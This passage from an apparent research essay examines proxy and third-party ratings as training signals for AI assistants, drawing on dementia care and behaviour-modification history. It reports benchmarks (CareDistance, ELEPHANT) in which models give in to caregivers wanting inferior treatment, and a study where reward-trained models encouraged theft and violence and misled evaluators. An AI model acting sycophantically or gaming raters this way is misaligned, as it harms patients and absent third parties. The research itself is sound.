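These results are averages across emotions, and similar readers matched or beat the models on grief, sadness and curiosity. The models did better overall because they found more of the emotions the writers had marked, though their labels were right no more often than those of similar readers. Kappa between the writers and either kind of labeller ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. The writers' own labels are an imperfect standard, because they were labelling posts up to a year old and marking what they thought the text expressed.

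An AI judge that scores assistants by reading notes about residents might underrate the residents' distress. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) reports tests in which language models appraised distressing situations as less unpleasant and less unfair in the third person than in the first, though the size of the shift depended on the model.

Training in empathy doesn't necessarily bring a rater's judgements closer to the recipient's. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), people who had sought emotional support reported how understood, accepted and cared for they felt. The median weighted kappa for agreement with these reports was 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for trained experts. However, the support seekers mostly used the top three points of the scale, which lowers their agreement with anyone who rates more strictly. In *SENSE-7*, Suh,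 Le and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 109 office workers as they talked with AI systems and found that judgements of empathy varied considerably between people. A language model that read the conversations identified the correct rating level, out of five, 49% of the time.

### Readers and recipients of AI replies

Outside readers can be very impressed by an AI's emotional support. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments with 556 people, who read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences. Each account came with one reply from a person and one from a GPT-4 model. In the third experiment, the human replies came from trained volunteers at a crisis line. Readers who did not know who wrote each reply rated the AI's compassion 0.83 points higher on a five-point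 scale. When the replies were correctly labelled, the AI's lead fell to 0.38 points.

The researchers had written the accounts themselves, so there was no recipient to ask. The volunteers were also trained to help people by telephone, but here they had to do it in writing. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, got a similar result with relationship advice. Readers rated the quality of the AI's advice at 4.02 out of 5 and the human advice at 3.58. Their beliefs about who wrote the advice made no significant difference in the first experiment.

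Results are more mixed when recipients do the rating. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), AI-written messages made recipients feel more heard than human-written ones did, but recipients felt less heard when they believed a message came from an AI. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues, these effects cancelled out when the labels were accurate, so recipients felt equally heard by AI and humans. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of the label in nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote every reply, and participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they were labelled as human-written.

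Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let recipients choose between human and AI replies and told them truthfully which they were getting. In their fourth study, 148 people described six of their own experiences and chose a human reply 58% of the time. Most later received one reply of each kind. They rated the AI's reply as more empathic by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale, and felt more heard by the same margin. Each person had picked an AI reply for one experience and a human reply for another, and might have saved the more delicate matter for a human, so the comparison isn't quite even. The people who wrote the human replies were also strangers from an online panel, not trained helpers. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of recent work, describes the same general pattern: people rate the AI's wording higher, mark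 it down if they think an AI wrote it, and still tend to prefer empathy from a human.

The result can differ in a live exchange. *The Illusion of Empathy* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2024) analysed 155 text conversations about news articles. People rated chatbots as less empathetic than human partners but rated the conversations with chatbots as better. A "Bot" tag identified the chatbots, but this probably doesn't fully explain their lower empathy ratings, because GPT-4o also rated them as less empathetic without being told which speakers were chatbots.

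Outsiders can be right about AI replies, and recipients sometimes agree with them, but outsiders may also reward qualities that don't help the recipient. In a follow-up to *AI can help people feel heard*, outside raters judged the AI better at offering emotional support while avoiding excessive practical suggestions. The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* reports research in which practical suggestions improved people's emotional state, whoever wrote them, while adding or removing validation made no difference to how helpful the messages were. A developer who trained an assistant on outsiders' praise for validation could therefore make it less helpful even though it sounded kinder.

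### Which errors training exploits

A rater's scores can differ greatly from the affected person's own and still train a good assistant, as long as both give the same action the highest score.

Suppose three care workers try to score the walk, the distraction and the persuasion as Ruth would, at 4, 1 and −3. Joan scores too high on some days and too low on others. Carol always scores five points too low. Denise takes off two points for each unit of extra work. The walk makes three units, the distraction one and the persuasion none. The last column uses the same starting probabilities as before, with β = 1.

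| Rater | Walk | Distraction | Persuasion | Chance of a walk after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan (average of many ratings) | 4 | 1 | −3 | 98% |
| Carol | −1 | −4 | −8 | 98% |
| Denise | −2 | −1 | −3 | 41% |

Carol's harshness has no effect, because taking five points off every score multiplies every term in the calculation by e⁻⁵, and dividing by the total cancels that factor. Joan's errors are *noise*, and they do harm only when there are few ratings. If her errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, a single rating of each option will put distraction above the walk about 24% of the time. With an average of 25 ratings for each option, that will almost never happen.

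Denise's error depends on what the assistant does, so the assistant can exploit it by making less work. Her scores are still closer to Ruth's than Carol's are, at 2.7 points away on average compared with five. An average gap doesn't show whether the assistant can exploit a rater's error, so the one-point gap for nursing staff in RightTimePlaceCare doesn't make staff ratings safe to train on, and the 4.7-point gap for carers at home doesn't by itself make theirs unsafe.

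The carers' preference for middle answers adds to the problem. Halving Ruth's scores to 2, 0.5 and −1.5 keeps their order but makes them easier to outweigh. If a care worker takes off only one point per unit of work, Ruth's full scores become 1, 0 and −3, which still puts the walk first, but the halved scores become −1, −0.5 and −1.5, which puts distraction first.

A constant offset in a rater's scores can matter when a developer pools ratings from different people. If harsh relatives score the assistant in private homes and milder staff score it in institutions, a reward model may score the assistant's behaviour in institutions higher because the raters there were milder. An offset can also matter when scores add up over a conversation, because if a rater gives every turn a negative score, the assistant gets a higher total by ending the conversation early.

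The dementia studies can't show how common raters like Denise are. They mostly compare one person with another, whereas training compares different actions towards the same person. A nurse who misjudges how happy Ruth is compared with other residents might still notice that she is happier after a walk. They also don't show that relieving a carer's burden *causes* the carer to give higher ratings, although the links between ratings and carer burden or staff distress make that plausible.

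### When the person cannot answer

Self-reports may be a poor standard for people with severe dementia or very young children. Dementia can affect memory, attention, the sense of time and awareness of the illness, and toddlers can't fill in a questionnaire. In RightTimePlaceCare, only people who scored at least 3 on a 30-point test of cognition rated themselves, and 1,330 of the 2,014 people in the sample had total scores from both themselves and a caregiver. Among those who could answer, Römhild and colleagues found no sign that the gap between self-ratings and caregivers' ratings depended on the severity of cognitive impairment, though several earlier studies had found that it did.

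When a person can no longer answer for themselves, a proxy's judgement may be the best evidence there is. But a carer's tiredness and distress can still affect their ratings, and there are no longer any ratings from the person to compare them with. Proxies are therefore most necessary where their accuracy is hardest to check. A parent's rating of a toddler's day has the same weakness.

When a person and their carer disagree, the disagreement doesn't show who is right. In RightTimePlaceCare, their average answers differed most on memory (2.1 from the person, 1.5 from the carer) and the ability to do chores (2.2 and 1.6). A carer may well be the better judge of those, since someone with dementia may not remember their lapses. Whether life as a whole is good is a different question. Römhild and colleagues point to the "disability paradox", in which many people with severe disabilities report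 a good quality of life that outsiders don't see. They also mention that people's standards can shift as they adapt to an illness, so a patient and a carer may mean different things by "good".

People can also miss things in what an AI tells them. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), lay raters spotted only 60% of the instances of endorsement that two trained annotators had both marked in an AI's emotional support, and they gave similar helpfulness ratings to versions of the AI that behaved differently. Raters can agree with each other and still be inaccurate. In Robertson and colleagues' review, relatives and staff gave residents similar average scores, but both groups may have scored them lower than the residents would have scored themselves.

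## Programmes judged by teachers, parents and care staff

Schools, clinics and care homes ran programmes to change people's behaviour long before anyone trained a language model on ratings. Teachers, parents or staff usually chose the goals and judged the results. Researchers have since counted which behaviours those adults wanted to change and how often anyone asked the people in the programmes for their views.

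### Order, quiet and stillness

In the 1960s psychologists began testing behaviour modification in ordinary classrooms. A teacher rewards a chosen behaviour, for instance with praise or tokens a child can trade for treats, and ignores or penalises other behaviour. The technique can get children to do more arithmetic or to sit still for longer, so it matters a great deal who chooses the behaviour to reward.

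Richard Winett and Robin Winkler reviewed this work in *Current Behavior Modification in the Classroom: Be Still, Be Quiet, Be Docile* (1972). They found that researchers had mostly tried to reduce behaviour that disturbed order, quiet and stillness, such as talking or leaving one's seat. The psychologist K. Daniel O'Leary replied that they had left out other studies, including some that targeted schoolwork. His criticism of the sample had some merit, since the review covered only 14 articles, all from the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*.

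Epstein and Hench (1979) conducted a broader review in *Behavior Modification in the Classroom*, covering all 170 relevant articles that four behaviour-modification journals had published by the end of 1976. They counted 258 pairings of a technique with a target behaviour. Conduct was the target in 66% of them and academic work in 34%, so the academic studies O'Leary had in mind existed but were a minority.

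In the journal that Winett and Winkler had criticised, academic work rose from 14% of targets up to 1968 to 48% in 1975–76. The change was smaller across all four journals, where conduct still accounted for 61% of targets in 1975–76. The methods softened more than the aims changed, with the share of interventions that relied on punishment or on withholding rewards falling from 33% to 12% over the same period.

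Epstein and Hench cite a 1972 experiment that tested a possible defence of these aims, that children have to sit still and pay attention before they can learn. When the researchers rewarded pupils for paying attention, they did so more, but their schoolwork did not improve. When the researchers rewarded schoolwork, it got better, and the pupils also became more disruptive. One experiment can't settle the matter, but in this one the behaviour that made the teacher's job easier was a poor guide to whether the children were learning.

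Even the rise in academic targets may make the field look slightly better than it is. Epstein and Hench point to evidence that teachers let a child's conduct influence how they assess the child's work. A teacher who sincerely tries to score learning may then give some of the marks for quietness, much as a care worker may rate Ruth's welfare higher because she has stopped asking for things.

### Who gets asked

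Classroom programmes were one branch of *applied behaviour analysis* (ABA), which uses rewards and other consequences to change behaviour that matters in daily life. Montrose Wolf, one of its founders, argued in *Social Validity* (1978) that counting behaviours could not show whether the field's work was worth doing. A programme has *social validity* if people judge its goals, methods and results acceptable and important. *Rethinking the Place of Qualitative Methods in Behavior Analysis* quotes Wolf's call for researchers to "develop systems that allow our consumers to provide us feedback".

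Agana, Sidener and colleagues (2026), in *Social validity as an interactive process*, set out the usual classification of a programme's "consumers". Direct consumers receive the service. Indirect consumers, such as caregivers and teachers, are strongly affected by it but don't receive it. Neighbours and bus drivers count as members of the immediate community, and supermarket staff who see someone use a new skill can also have a say. A researcher can therefore report good social validity for a child's programme without asking the child.

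Reviews seem to differ on how often the recipients of a programme are asked for their views. *A systematic review of social‐validity assessments* (Leif, Kelenc‐Gasior and colleagues, 2024) found that 160 studies in the Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis between 2010 and 2020 measured social validity, or 17.6% of those published. Direct recipients of the intervention gave feedback in most of the 160. But *Participation of Students With IDD in Social Validity Assessment of Function-Based Interventions* (Carpenter, Snodgrass and Walker, 2026) examined 142 reports of behaviour programmes for students with intellectual and developmental disabilities in American schools, and only 11 involved asking any of those students what they thought.

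The two reviews can both be right, because they count different people. The journal's studies include teenagers with diabetes who test their own blood sugar, adults doing body-weight exercises and parents learning to teach their children. All of them can fill in a questionnaire, and many chose to take part. "Recipient" is also ambiguous when a programme works through somebody else. If a researcher trains a mother to feed a child who refuses food, a review could count the mother as a direct recipient, although the child is the affected person.

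*A systematic review of mealtime training for caregivers* found 31 studies that assessed social validity. Thirty asked only parents, one asked parents and teachers, and none asked the people being fed. Twenty-five studies asked about the mealtime programme itself, and 24 of those reported that it was acceptable. These results are good evidence that parents liked the programmes, but almost no evidence of how the people being fed experienced them.

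Some of the people being fed may have been too young or too disabled to answer a questionnaire. Findings from *The effect of self-determination interventions on reading outcomes*, a review of programmes for older students with learning disabilities, fit that explanation. Only eight studies in the review reported social validity, but those usually asked the students. Researchers seem to ask the affected people when that is easy, and mostly ask someone else when it isn't. The people who can't easily answer are also the least able to object in other ways.

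Researchers also tend to collect opinions too late to affect the programme being judged. Agana and colleagues re-examined the studies in Leif's review, added five more, and recorded when each one collected opinions. Of the 165 studies, 123 did so after the programme had ended, 36 before it began and 24 while it was running. Some did so more than once, and 34 left the timing unclear. No study reported changing its programme in response to opinions collected at the end. When researchers made changes partway through, they changed the procedures but never the goals.

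A bad rating doesn't always lead to a change in the programme. Agana and colleagues describe a view among behaviour analysts that dissatisfaction may show a need for more explanation. For example, a parent who calls a token system bribery might approve of it more after hearing the evidence. Explaining is often sensible, but it means staff can raise the rating by changing the rater's mind. In another example, young people in a foster-care programme kept objecting to a points system that the staff believed in. The staff kept the system but let those who behaved well leave it, provided they returned if their behaviour got worse.

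Asking the child directly doesn't guarantee a frank answer either. *An Investigation into the Efficacy of Self-Monitoring* describes a programme to reduce repetitive movements or sounds in autistic children. The children's answers were mostly positive, but the researchers warn that the children may have been trying to please the adults. The caregivers approved of the procedures too, even though all three answered "neutral" when asked whether they had noticed a change in their sons.

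### What autistic adults think of the goals

Applied behaviour analysis (ABA) is one of the most common services for autistic children. Many autistic adults object that it rewards compliance and teaches children to hide their autistic traits, which is known as *masking*. A child who masks well may look like a success to the adults judging the programme. People who mask more tend to have worse mental health, though that correlation doesn't show which causes which.

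Baiden, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *The Social Validity of Behavioral Interventions*, asked 235 autistic adults to rate the field's usual goals. They recruited participants online through autism organisations and social media, including groups for autistic behaviour analysts and groups openly opposed to ABA. Two of the researchers are autistic. The questionnaire had 19 statements about goals and 22 about methods, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The researchers counted any degree of agreement as an endorsement.

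A majority endorsed ten of the 19 goals. The table shows a selection.

| Goal | Share who endorsed it | Average rating (1–6) |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing danger | 96.2% | 5.4 |
| Improving communication skills | 91.5% | 4.9 |
| Improving quality of life | 91.3% | 5.3 |
| Reducing self-injury | 90.9% | 5.1 |
| Learning rules of interaction | 68.8% | 4.0 |
| Reducing noncompliance | 26.8% | 2.4 |
| Increasing eye contact | 20.1% | 2.0 |
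| Reducing repetitive sounds | 19.0% | 2.0 |
| Reducing repetitive movements | 11.9% | 1.7 |
| Reducing fixations | 9.0% | 1.7 |

The repetitive movements and sounds are often called *stimming*, short for self-stimulatory behaviour. More than half the sample strongly disagreed with trying to reduce stimming or fixations, or to increase eye contact. Other people notice these behaviours and may find them odd. The participants overwhelmingly supported teaching children to communicate and keeping them safe, and objected mainly to goals that make a child look less autistic.

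On methods, 92% of participants wanted practitioners to focus on a child's internal thoughts and feelings, and 30% wanted a focus on external behaviour. Nearly all (99%) supported promoting communication by any technique that works, such as sign language or a speech-generating device, but only 13% supported focusing mainly on speech. Children who can communicate their needs should play a leading role in setting goals, according to 95%. A leading role for professionals was also supported by 65%, and one for parents by 62%, so most did not want the child to decide alone.

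The sample has large gaps. Only 70 of the 235 said they had received behavioural intervention as children, and the average age at formal diagnosis was about 25. About 82% were White, and roughly a quarter had identified themselves as autistic without a diagnosis. Everyone had to read and complete an online survey, which excluded many of the people who now receive the most intensive programmes. An adult who finds eye contact painful may also be a poor guide to what a particular non-speaking six-year-old wants.

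People who had been through behavioural intervention did not clearly differ from the rest in the goals they endorsed, but the data were too limited to rule out a real difference. The wording may also have affected the results. The researchers suspect that "support" would have provoked milder reactions than "intervention", and the statements gave no reason for pursuing a goal. Someone who opposes reducing fixations in general might welcome help with an interest that interferes with their schoolwork.

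Reformers inside behaviour analysis accept much of the criticism but deny that the problem lies in the science. Mathur, Renz and Tarbox (2024), in *Affirming Neurodiversity within Applied Behavior Analysis*, note that the first edition of a classic ABA textbook listed 19 considerations for choosing and ranking the behaviours to change. None concerned whether the behaviour differed from that of non-autistic people. They think a few sources may have had an outsized influence on daily practice, including the work of Ole Ivar Lovaas. In his 1987 study of intensive therapy, Lovaas presented becoming indistinguishable from other children as a success. The reformers want practitioners to choose goals by the client's own values, record the client's mood, and respond when a client stops going along with a session. Families and clinicians would still have a say.

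A textbook shows what the field recommends, which may differ from what practitioners do. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, another reply from within the field, concedes that published studies don't commonly include autistic people in choosing goals, and adds that nobody knows whether clinics and homes include them more often. Newer forms of ABA follow the child's interests more and use more natural rewards, which the adults in the survey preferred to sweets and stickers. But Baiden and colleagues note that few studies of these newer programmes explicitly focus on alternatives to speech. As in the classrooms of the 1970s, a gentler method can still serve a goal that the child would not have chosen.

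### A boy rewarded for masculine play

Lovaas had earlier worked on a case in which everyone who judged the programme was satisfied. *Behavioral Treatment of Deviant Sex-Role Behaviors in a Male Child* (1974) describes how he and George Rekers treated a boy of nearly five, whom they called Kraig. The boy liked dolls and dressing up in women's clothes, which worried his parents.

In a playroom at the University of California, Los Angeles, researchers told a boy's mother through an earphone to smile and talk to him when he played with toys they classed as masculine, and to ignore him when he played with those they classed as feminine. At home, his parents gave him blue tokens for masculine behaviour, which he could exchange for treats, and red tokens for feminine behaviour. He lost blue tokens or received other penalties for red ones, including spanking by his father.

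The feminine behaviour declined, and Rekers and Lovaas reported that the boy's behaviour had become normal for his sex. Their main measures were counts of how he played and behaved, which could not show whether he wanted to change or had just learned to avoid the consequences of not changing. Their reasons for treating him did include his welfare, as they expected other children to ridicule him and thought he would face serious difficulties as an adult. In 1977 Winkler, who had co-written the classroom review, objected in the same journal that the evidence did not justify training children into conventional sex roles.

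The boy's real name was Kirk Murphy. He killed himself in 2003, at 38. His mother, brother and sister told CNN in 2011 that they blamed the treatment, and his brother recalled moving some of the red tokens to his own pile to spare Kirk a beating. Rekers replied that it would be scientifically inaccurate to assume that therapy had caused a suicide decades later. He was right that one case can't establish the cause, and the family was recalling events while grieving. But they described things the published measures could not have detected, and the study had been regarded as a success in the literature for more than thirty years. The journal published an expression of concern about it in 2020.

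### Sedated residents

A care home can also quieten a resident with drugs. Antipsychotics treat conditions such as schizophrenia, but nursing homes also give them to people with dementia who shout, wander or resist care. The US Food and Drug Administration warns that the drugs increase the risk of death in older people with dementia. They may still be justified when nothing else has worked and the person is in severe distress or a danger to others.

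In *"They Want Docile"* (2018), Human Rights Watch estimated that in an average week American nursing homes gave antipsychotics to more than 179,000 residents who had no diagnosis for which the drugs were approved. Its researchers visited 109 homes in six states and interviewed residents, relatives, staff and officials. Some of the staff said that homes used the drugs to make residents easier to manage, often without proper consent. The interviews were not a random sample, so they can't show how often homes gave the drugs for that reason.

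Official figures suggest the practice has become less common. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees nursing homes, tracks the share of long-stay residents who receive an antipsychotic. That share fell from 23.9% at the end of 2011 to about 14.6% in figures the agency cited in 2025. But the measure excludes residents with a few conditions, including schizophrenia, and homes themselves report who has them. The health department's inspector general found in 2021 that nearly a third of the residents whom homes had reported as having schizophrenia in 2018 had no Medicare claims for treating it.

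In 2025 the agency announced that it would check the homes' reports against insurance claims, and calculated that this would raise the national figure to about 17%. Some of the gap could come from sloppy records or missing claims, or from homes that kept giving the drug but changed the diagnosis. Either way, a regulator who relied on the homes' reports underestimated how many residents they were sedating.

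### From human programmes to trained AI

None of this research varied who judged a programme to see whether its goals would change, so it can't show that third-party judgement caused the bad goals. The adults may have wanted quiet for their own sake, but they may also have been sincerely wrong about what was good for the child, or have shared the prejudices of their time. The research does show that a field can collect favourable ratings for decades without learning what the affected people think of its aims, and that the adults' approval did not reliably expose goals many of those people would reject. The carers' ratings of quality of life also suggest that people can miss a good deal about someone they are close to every day.

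These programmes differ from a trained AI in how the target gets chosen. In every one of these cases, somebody decided what should change, such as that children should stay in their seats or that Kirk should stop playing with dolls. They usually wrote it down, so Winett and Winkler could find the targets by reading the articles. With a trained AI, nobody would have to decide that Ruth should lose her wish to go outdoors. The developer would write down only that the assistant should get high scores from care workers, and training would make persuasion more common if persuasion scored well. A critic might therefore read every document in the company and find nothing to object to.

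This difference could also make the AI safer. Adults with a theory can pursue a goal for months, using tokens and spankings if necessary. Training can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces at least occasionally and that the raters happen to reward. A developer who discovers a bad pattern can also retrain every copy of the assistant, which is much quicker than changing the habits of a profession.

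However, people who carry out a programme can have second thoughts. Researchers publishing in the Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis turned towards schoolwork in the years around Winett and Winkler's criticism, and Kirk's brother moved the tokens. An assistant trained on care workers' scores has no comparable reason to hold back unless its instructions or other training provide one. Developers can test how well such instructions and training work when the person giving the orders and the person affected want different things.

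## Tests of AI systems that answer to one person and affect another

A parent who asks a chatbot how to treat a sick child is the user, though the advice affects the child. Chatbots are prone to *sycophancy*, agreeing with or flattering users even when this makes their answers less accurate or their advice worse, and in these conversations it can harm someone other than the user. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) call this third-party sycophancy in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*. They built a benchmark, CareDistance, to measure how often AI advisers give in to a caregiver who wants the wrong treatment.

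### Caregivers who ask for the wrong treatment

CareDistance contains 450 cases, 150 each from elder care, paediatrics and veterinary medicine. A language model wrote them from clinical guidelines and professional reference material. Each case includes a description of a patient, an open question about care, a recommended answer and a clinically inferior one. In one case, a four-month-old baby spits up after feeds and sometimes cries and arches her back, but is feeding and growing well. The guideline advises against acid-suppressing medicine, and the inferior answer is to start it.

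The researchers kept the medical facts of each case fixed and varied the caregiver in 13 ways. One version only asks the question, one asks for the inferior treatment, and one asks for the recommended treatment. The other ten use five personas, each appearing once with a wish for the inferior treatment and once without. The personas stress what is practically manageable, appeal to their values, look for validation, claim to know the patient best, or express fear and guilt.

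GPT-5.6 Luna played the caregiver for up to five turns and kept to the assigned preference throughout. The models under test played a physician or vet and did not see the guideline. GPT-6 Luna judged their replies against the guideline and stopped at the first one whose care plan would put the patient at a meaningful disadvantage. It could accept a clinically established alternative to the recommended treatment.

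The main result is the *switch rate*, the share of cases that led to inappropriate advice by the fifth turn, counting only cases in which the model first gave appropriate advice to the neutral caregiver. Models sometimes start giving inappropriate advice in a long conversation even when nobody pressures them, so the researchers subtracted the switch rate for the neutral caregiver.

| Model | Appropriate first reply to a neutral caregiver | Switch rate, neutral caregiver | Switch rate, caregiver wants inferior care | Increase (points) |
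|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.4% | 3.9% | 33.9% | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.1% | 4.2% | 32.7% | 28.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.9% | 15.8% | 44.4% | 28.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 19.3% | 70.2% | 51.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88.0% | 27.5% | 37.5% | 10.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 74.4% | 40.8% | 74.9% | 34.1 |

The increase ranged from 10.0 to 51.1 percentage points. It doesn't always equal the gap between the columns because of rounding and a few missing conversations. A seventh model, Muse Spark 1.3, did better, with increases of 6.2 points in elder care and 11.3 in paediatrics, but the researchers did not test it on the veterinary cases.

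Most models rarely switched on their first reply. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 7.1% of cases, and had switched in 42.0% after one follow-up. In one version of the baby's case, the parent said medicine was the only option they could realistically manage. Claude Sonnet 5 advised against medicine. When the parent repeated the point without reporting new symptoms, the model offered to write a prescription while still explaining the risks.

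Switching depended more on which treatment the caregiver wanted than on how they talked. The personas alone raised switching by only 2.0 to 6.9 points, and when caregivers asked for the *recommended* treatment, every model in the table stayed within three points of its neutral rate. But requests for inferior care were more persuasive when they came with a practical reason, as they usually would from a care home that wants quiet afternoons. GPT-5.6 Sol's switch rate rose from 33.9% to 65.2% when the caregiver wanted inferior care and also stressed what was manageable.

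The judge rated the potential harm as moderate or severe in 78.0% to 91.4% of the first failures with a caregiver who wanted inferior care and had no persona. These ratings measure how bad the harm would be if it happened, not how likely it is.

### How human reviewers scored the conversations

Two medical trainees independently reviewed 60 of the elder-care and paediatric conversations, looking for the first inappropriate reply in each, if there was one. The conversations formed 30 pairs with the same case and model, in which one caregiver was neutral and the other wanted inferior care. One trainee agreed with the automatic judge on 80.0% of the conversations and the other on 73.3%. The trainees agreed with each other on 78.3%.

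The trainees' scores, however, showed a much smaller effect of the caregiver's preference than the judge's did. Switching rose by 20.0 points in one trainee's scores and 16.7 in the other's, compared with 46.7 in the judge's, and the trainees' 95% confidence intervals reached or crossed zero.

The difference comes almost entirely from the neutral conversations. When the caregiver wanted inferior care, the judge found 14 failures in 30 conversations and the trainees found 14 and 13. In the neutral conversations, the judge found none and each trainee found eight. But the researchers had picked only neutral conversations that the judge had already passed, so its count had to be zero and it could only have erred there by missing failures. This selection inflated the 46.7-point figure. The trainees' results still point in the same direction as the main study, but 30 pairs are too few to say how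 large the effect is.

### When the patient makes the same request

In 112 of the elder-care cases, the patients could plausibly have asked for advice themselves. The researchers ran each of these cases twice, with the patient requesting an inferior treatment in one version and the patient's adult child requesting the same treatment in the other. Across the six models in the table, the request raised switching by 35.4 points when it came from the patient and by 33.4 when it came from the adult child. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 8.3 points lower for adult children to 4.5 points higher, so a modest difference either way is possible.

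The models gave in to patients about as readily as to people deciding for a patient. An adviser might be expected to give in more readily to the patient, because a patient who understands the risks can usually turn down a treatment. Under the American Medical Association's guidance, which Mishra and colleagues cite, people deciding for someone else should follow the patient's known wishes or best interests. Mishra and colleagues don't assume that the right medical recommendation depends on who is asking, and they count giving in as a failure in both cases.

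The models also seldom tried to find out what the patient wanted. In the elder-care conversations where a caregiver pushed for inferior care, the researchers checked the first inappropriate reply or, if there wasn't one, the reply on the fifth turn. The model asked about the patient's wishes, or advised the caregiver to check them, in 12.6% of the inappropriate replies and 17.5% of the appropriate fifth-turn replies. These figures may be somewhat low, since a model could have asked earlier in the conversation. With a neutral caregiver, the overall rate was only 2.4%. Models seem to raise the patient's wishes more often when a caregiver has a questionable plan than when the caregiver just wants advice.

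### Telling the model to put the patient first

Developers could instruct a model to put the patient first. Mishra and colleagues tried this with three models in the paediatric cases, adding an instruction that described the patient as the primary beneficiary. They told the models to consider the caregiver's preferences while prioritising appropriate care, to explain why an unsuitable request was unsuitable, and to offer alternatives. They also warned the models that monitoring a bad treatment doesn't make it a good one.

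The instruction helped Claude Sonnet 5 most. Its switch rate with a caregiver who wanted inferior care fell from 64.8% to 48.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell only from 37.3% to 34.5%, which could be due to chance. Its improvement was clearer when the caregiver also had a persona (from 40.1% to 32.4%). Qwen 3 8B barely improved under pressure and switched more often when the caregiver was neutral. The instruction combined several pieces of advice, so the warning about bad treatments may have contributed as much to the gains as the statement about whose interests come first.

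CareDistance scores advice against clinical guidance, so an adviser could follow this instruction perfectly and still ignore what the patient wants. If a daughter passes on her mother's reasons for refusing the recommended treatment, the benchmark could treat the daughter's request as the inferior preference unless the case description mentioned the refusal. The caregivers were also simulated and unusually persistent, so the switch rates don't show how often real families get bad advice. The study tested models already trained by their developers and didn't train any on caregivers' ratings, so it can't show which part of the training caused the models to switch.

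### Quarrels with someone who is absent

People also ask chatbots about their quarrels, usually without the other person there to give their side. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum called Am I the Asshole, where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was in the wrong. They took 1,591 posts whose writers had been judged not to be in the wrong and had GPT-4o retell each story from the point of view of the person at fault. The models then judged whether the narrator of each version was in the wrong.

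On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of the pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama-3-8B. The tests ran between March and September 2025, and newer models may do better. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a January 2026 course project by Wang, found less of this behaviour in DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons before it answers.

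An advantage of the paired stories is that a model can pass without matching Reddit's moral judgments, as long as it doesn't side with whoever is talking. But a retelling can make the guilty party sound better than they deserve, and a model can judge only the story it is given, so some of the 48% may reflect persuasive storytelling.

Cheng and colleagues also scored single replies, for example on whether they validated the user's feelings or perspective. On posts where readers had blamed the writer, the models validated the writer 50 percentage points more often than human commenters did. *FIGS* (2026), a rival benchmark, criticises this kind of score for counting warmth as sycophancy. It reports that deliberately cold replies passed ELEPHANT's tests, although most of them failed a FIGS test of whether a reply gives the right amount of validation. The criticism applies much less to the paired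 stories, where the score depends on the model's verdict rather than its tone.

Training may encourage AI systems to validate the user. Cheng and colleagues examined three datasets of preferences between AI replies, the kind of data developers use to fit reward models. Among replies to requests for advice, 38% of the preferred ones validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. The gap is small, but reward models learn consistent preferences, and the absent person had no part in choosing the replies.

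A companion study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, examined the effects on users and included three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic AI or a more critical one. In an example published by The Decoder, the sycophantic model validates a user's decision not to invite a sibling, while the critical one brings up the sibling's point of view.

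Cheng and colleagues report that people who received validation became less willing to take responsibility and apologise, and that users often prefer sycophantic models. A developer who trained a model on those users' satisfaction could therefore make the sibling less likely to get an apology. However, the experiments measured what users intended to do, and the participants did not include the siblings, partners and friends on the other side of these conflicts.

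### Training on the approval of simulated users

In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained models on users' satisfaction, and in some of their scenarios the user was not the only person at risk. Their simulated therapy clients wanted help with 12 kinds of problem. Most, such as drinking, gambling and smoking, chiefly endanger the client, but the list also included anger, theft and violence. The clients expressed a strong desire to do the harmful thing and gave good feedback when the chatbot supported them. After training, the chatbot encouraged theft, violence and drug use, and offered advice on how to go about them.

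Like Ruth, the victims of that theft and violence would have no way to lower the model's score. Williams and colleagues simulated only the clients' feedback, so the experiment can't show how badly the victims would have fared, or whether a model learns to harm other people more readily than it learns to harm its users. It does show that one person's approval can be enough to teach a model to encourage harm to someone else, even after safety training.

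Mixing standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Yet the models did better on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. A care assistant's written reasons for keeping Ruth indoors might sound just as considerate.

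Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will score it. A care worker who talks to Ruth's assistant every day is closer to a user, because the assistant could learn what the care worker likes to hear about the afternoon while it also learns about Ruth.

The study's use of simulated users is a weakness, but some evidence comes from real people. Williams and colleagues cite work by Jiaxin Wen and others, also from 2024, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, though these were the same users who gave the ratings.

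### When a third party objects and the user is happy

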